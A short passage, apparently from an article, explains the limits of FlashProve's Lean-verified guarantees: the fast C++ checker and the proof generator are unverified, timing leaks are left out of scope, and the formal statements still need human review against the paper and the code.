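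The team proved in Lean that nobody can feasibly get FlashProve to accept a false claim and that its proofs don't reveal the model's weights. But FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean and the code that runs, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three agree. FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs. The slow one, written in Lean, accepts only what the theorem covers. Customers would normally use the fast one, written in C++, which has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test.

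The program that produces the proofs is unverified too. A bug in it can't make a correct checker accept a false claim, just as a bug in CompCert's register allocator can't make its proved checker accept a wrong allocation. But a bug could leak information about the weights. The program's running time could also leak information, and Anthropic left timing out of this version. Anthropic supplies an interactive visualiser for the Lean statements because someone still has to read them and compare them with the paper and the code.
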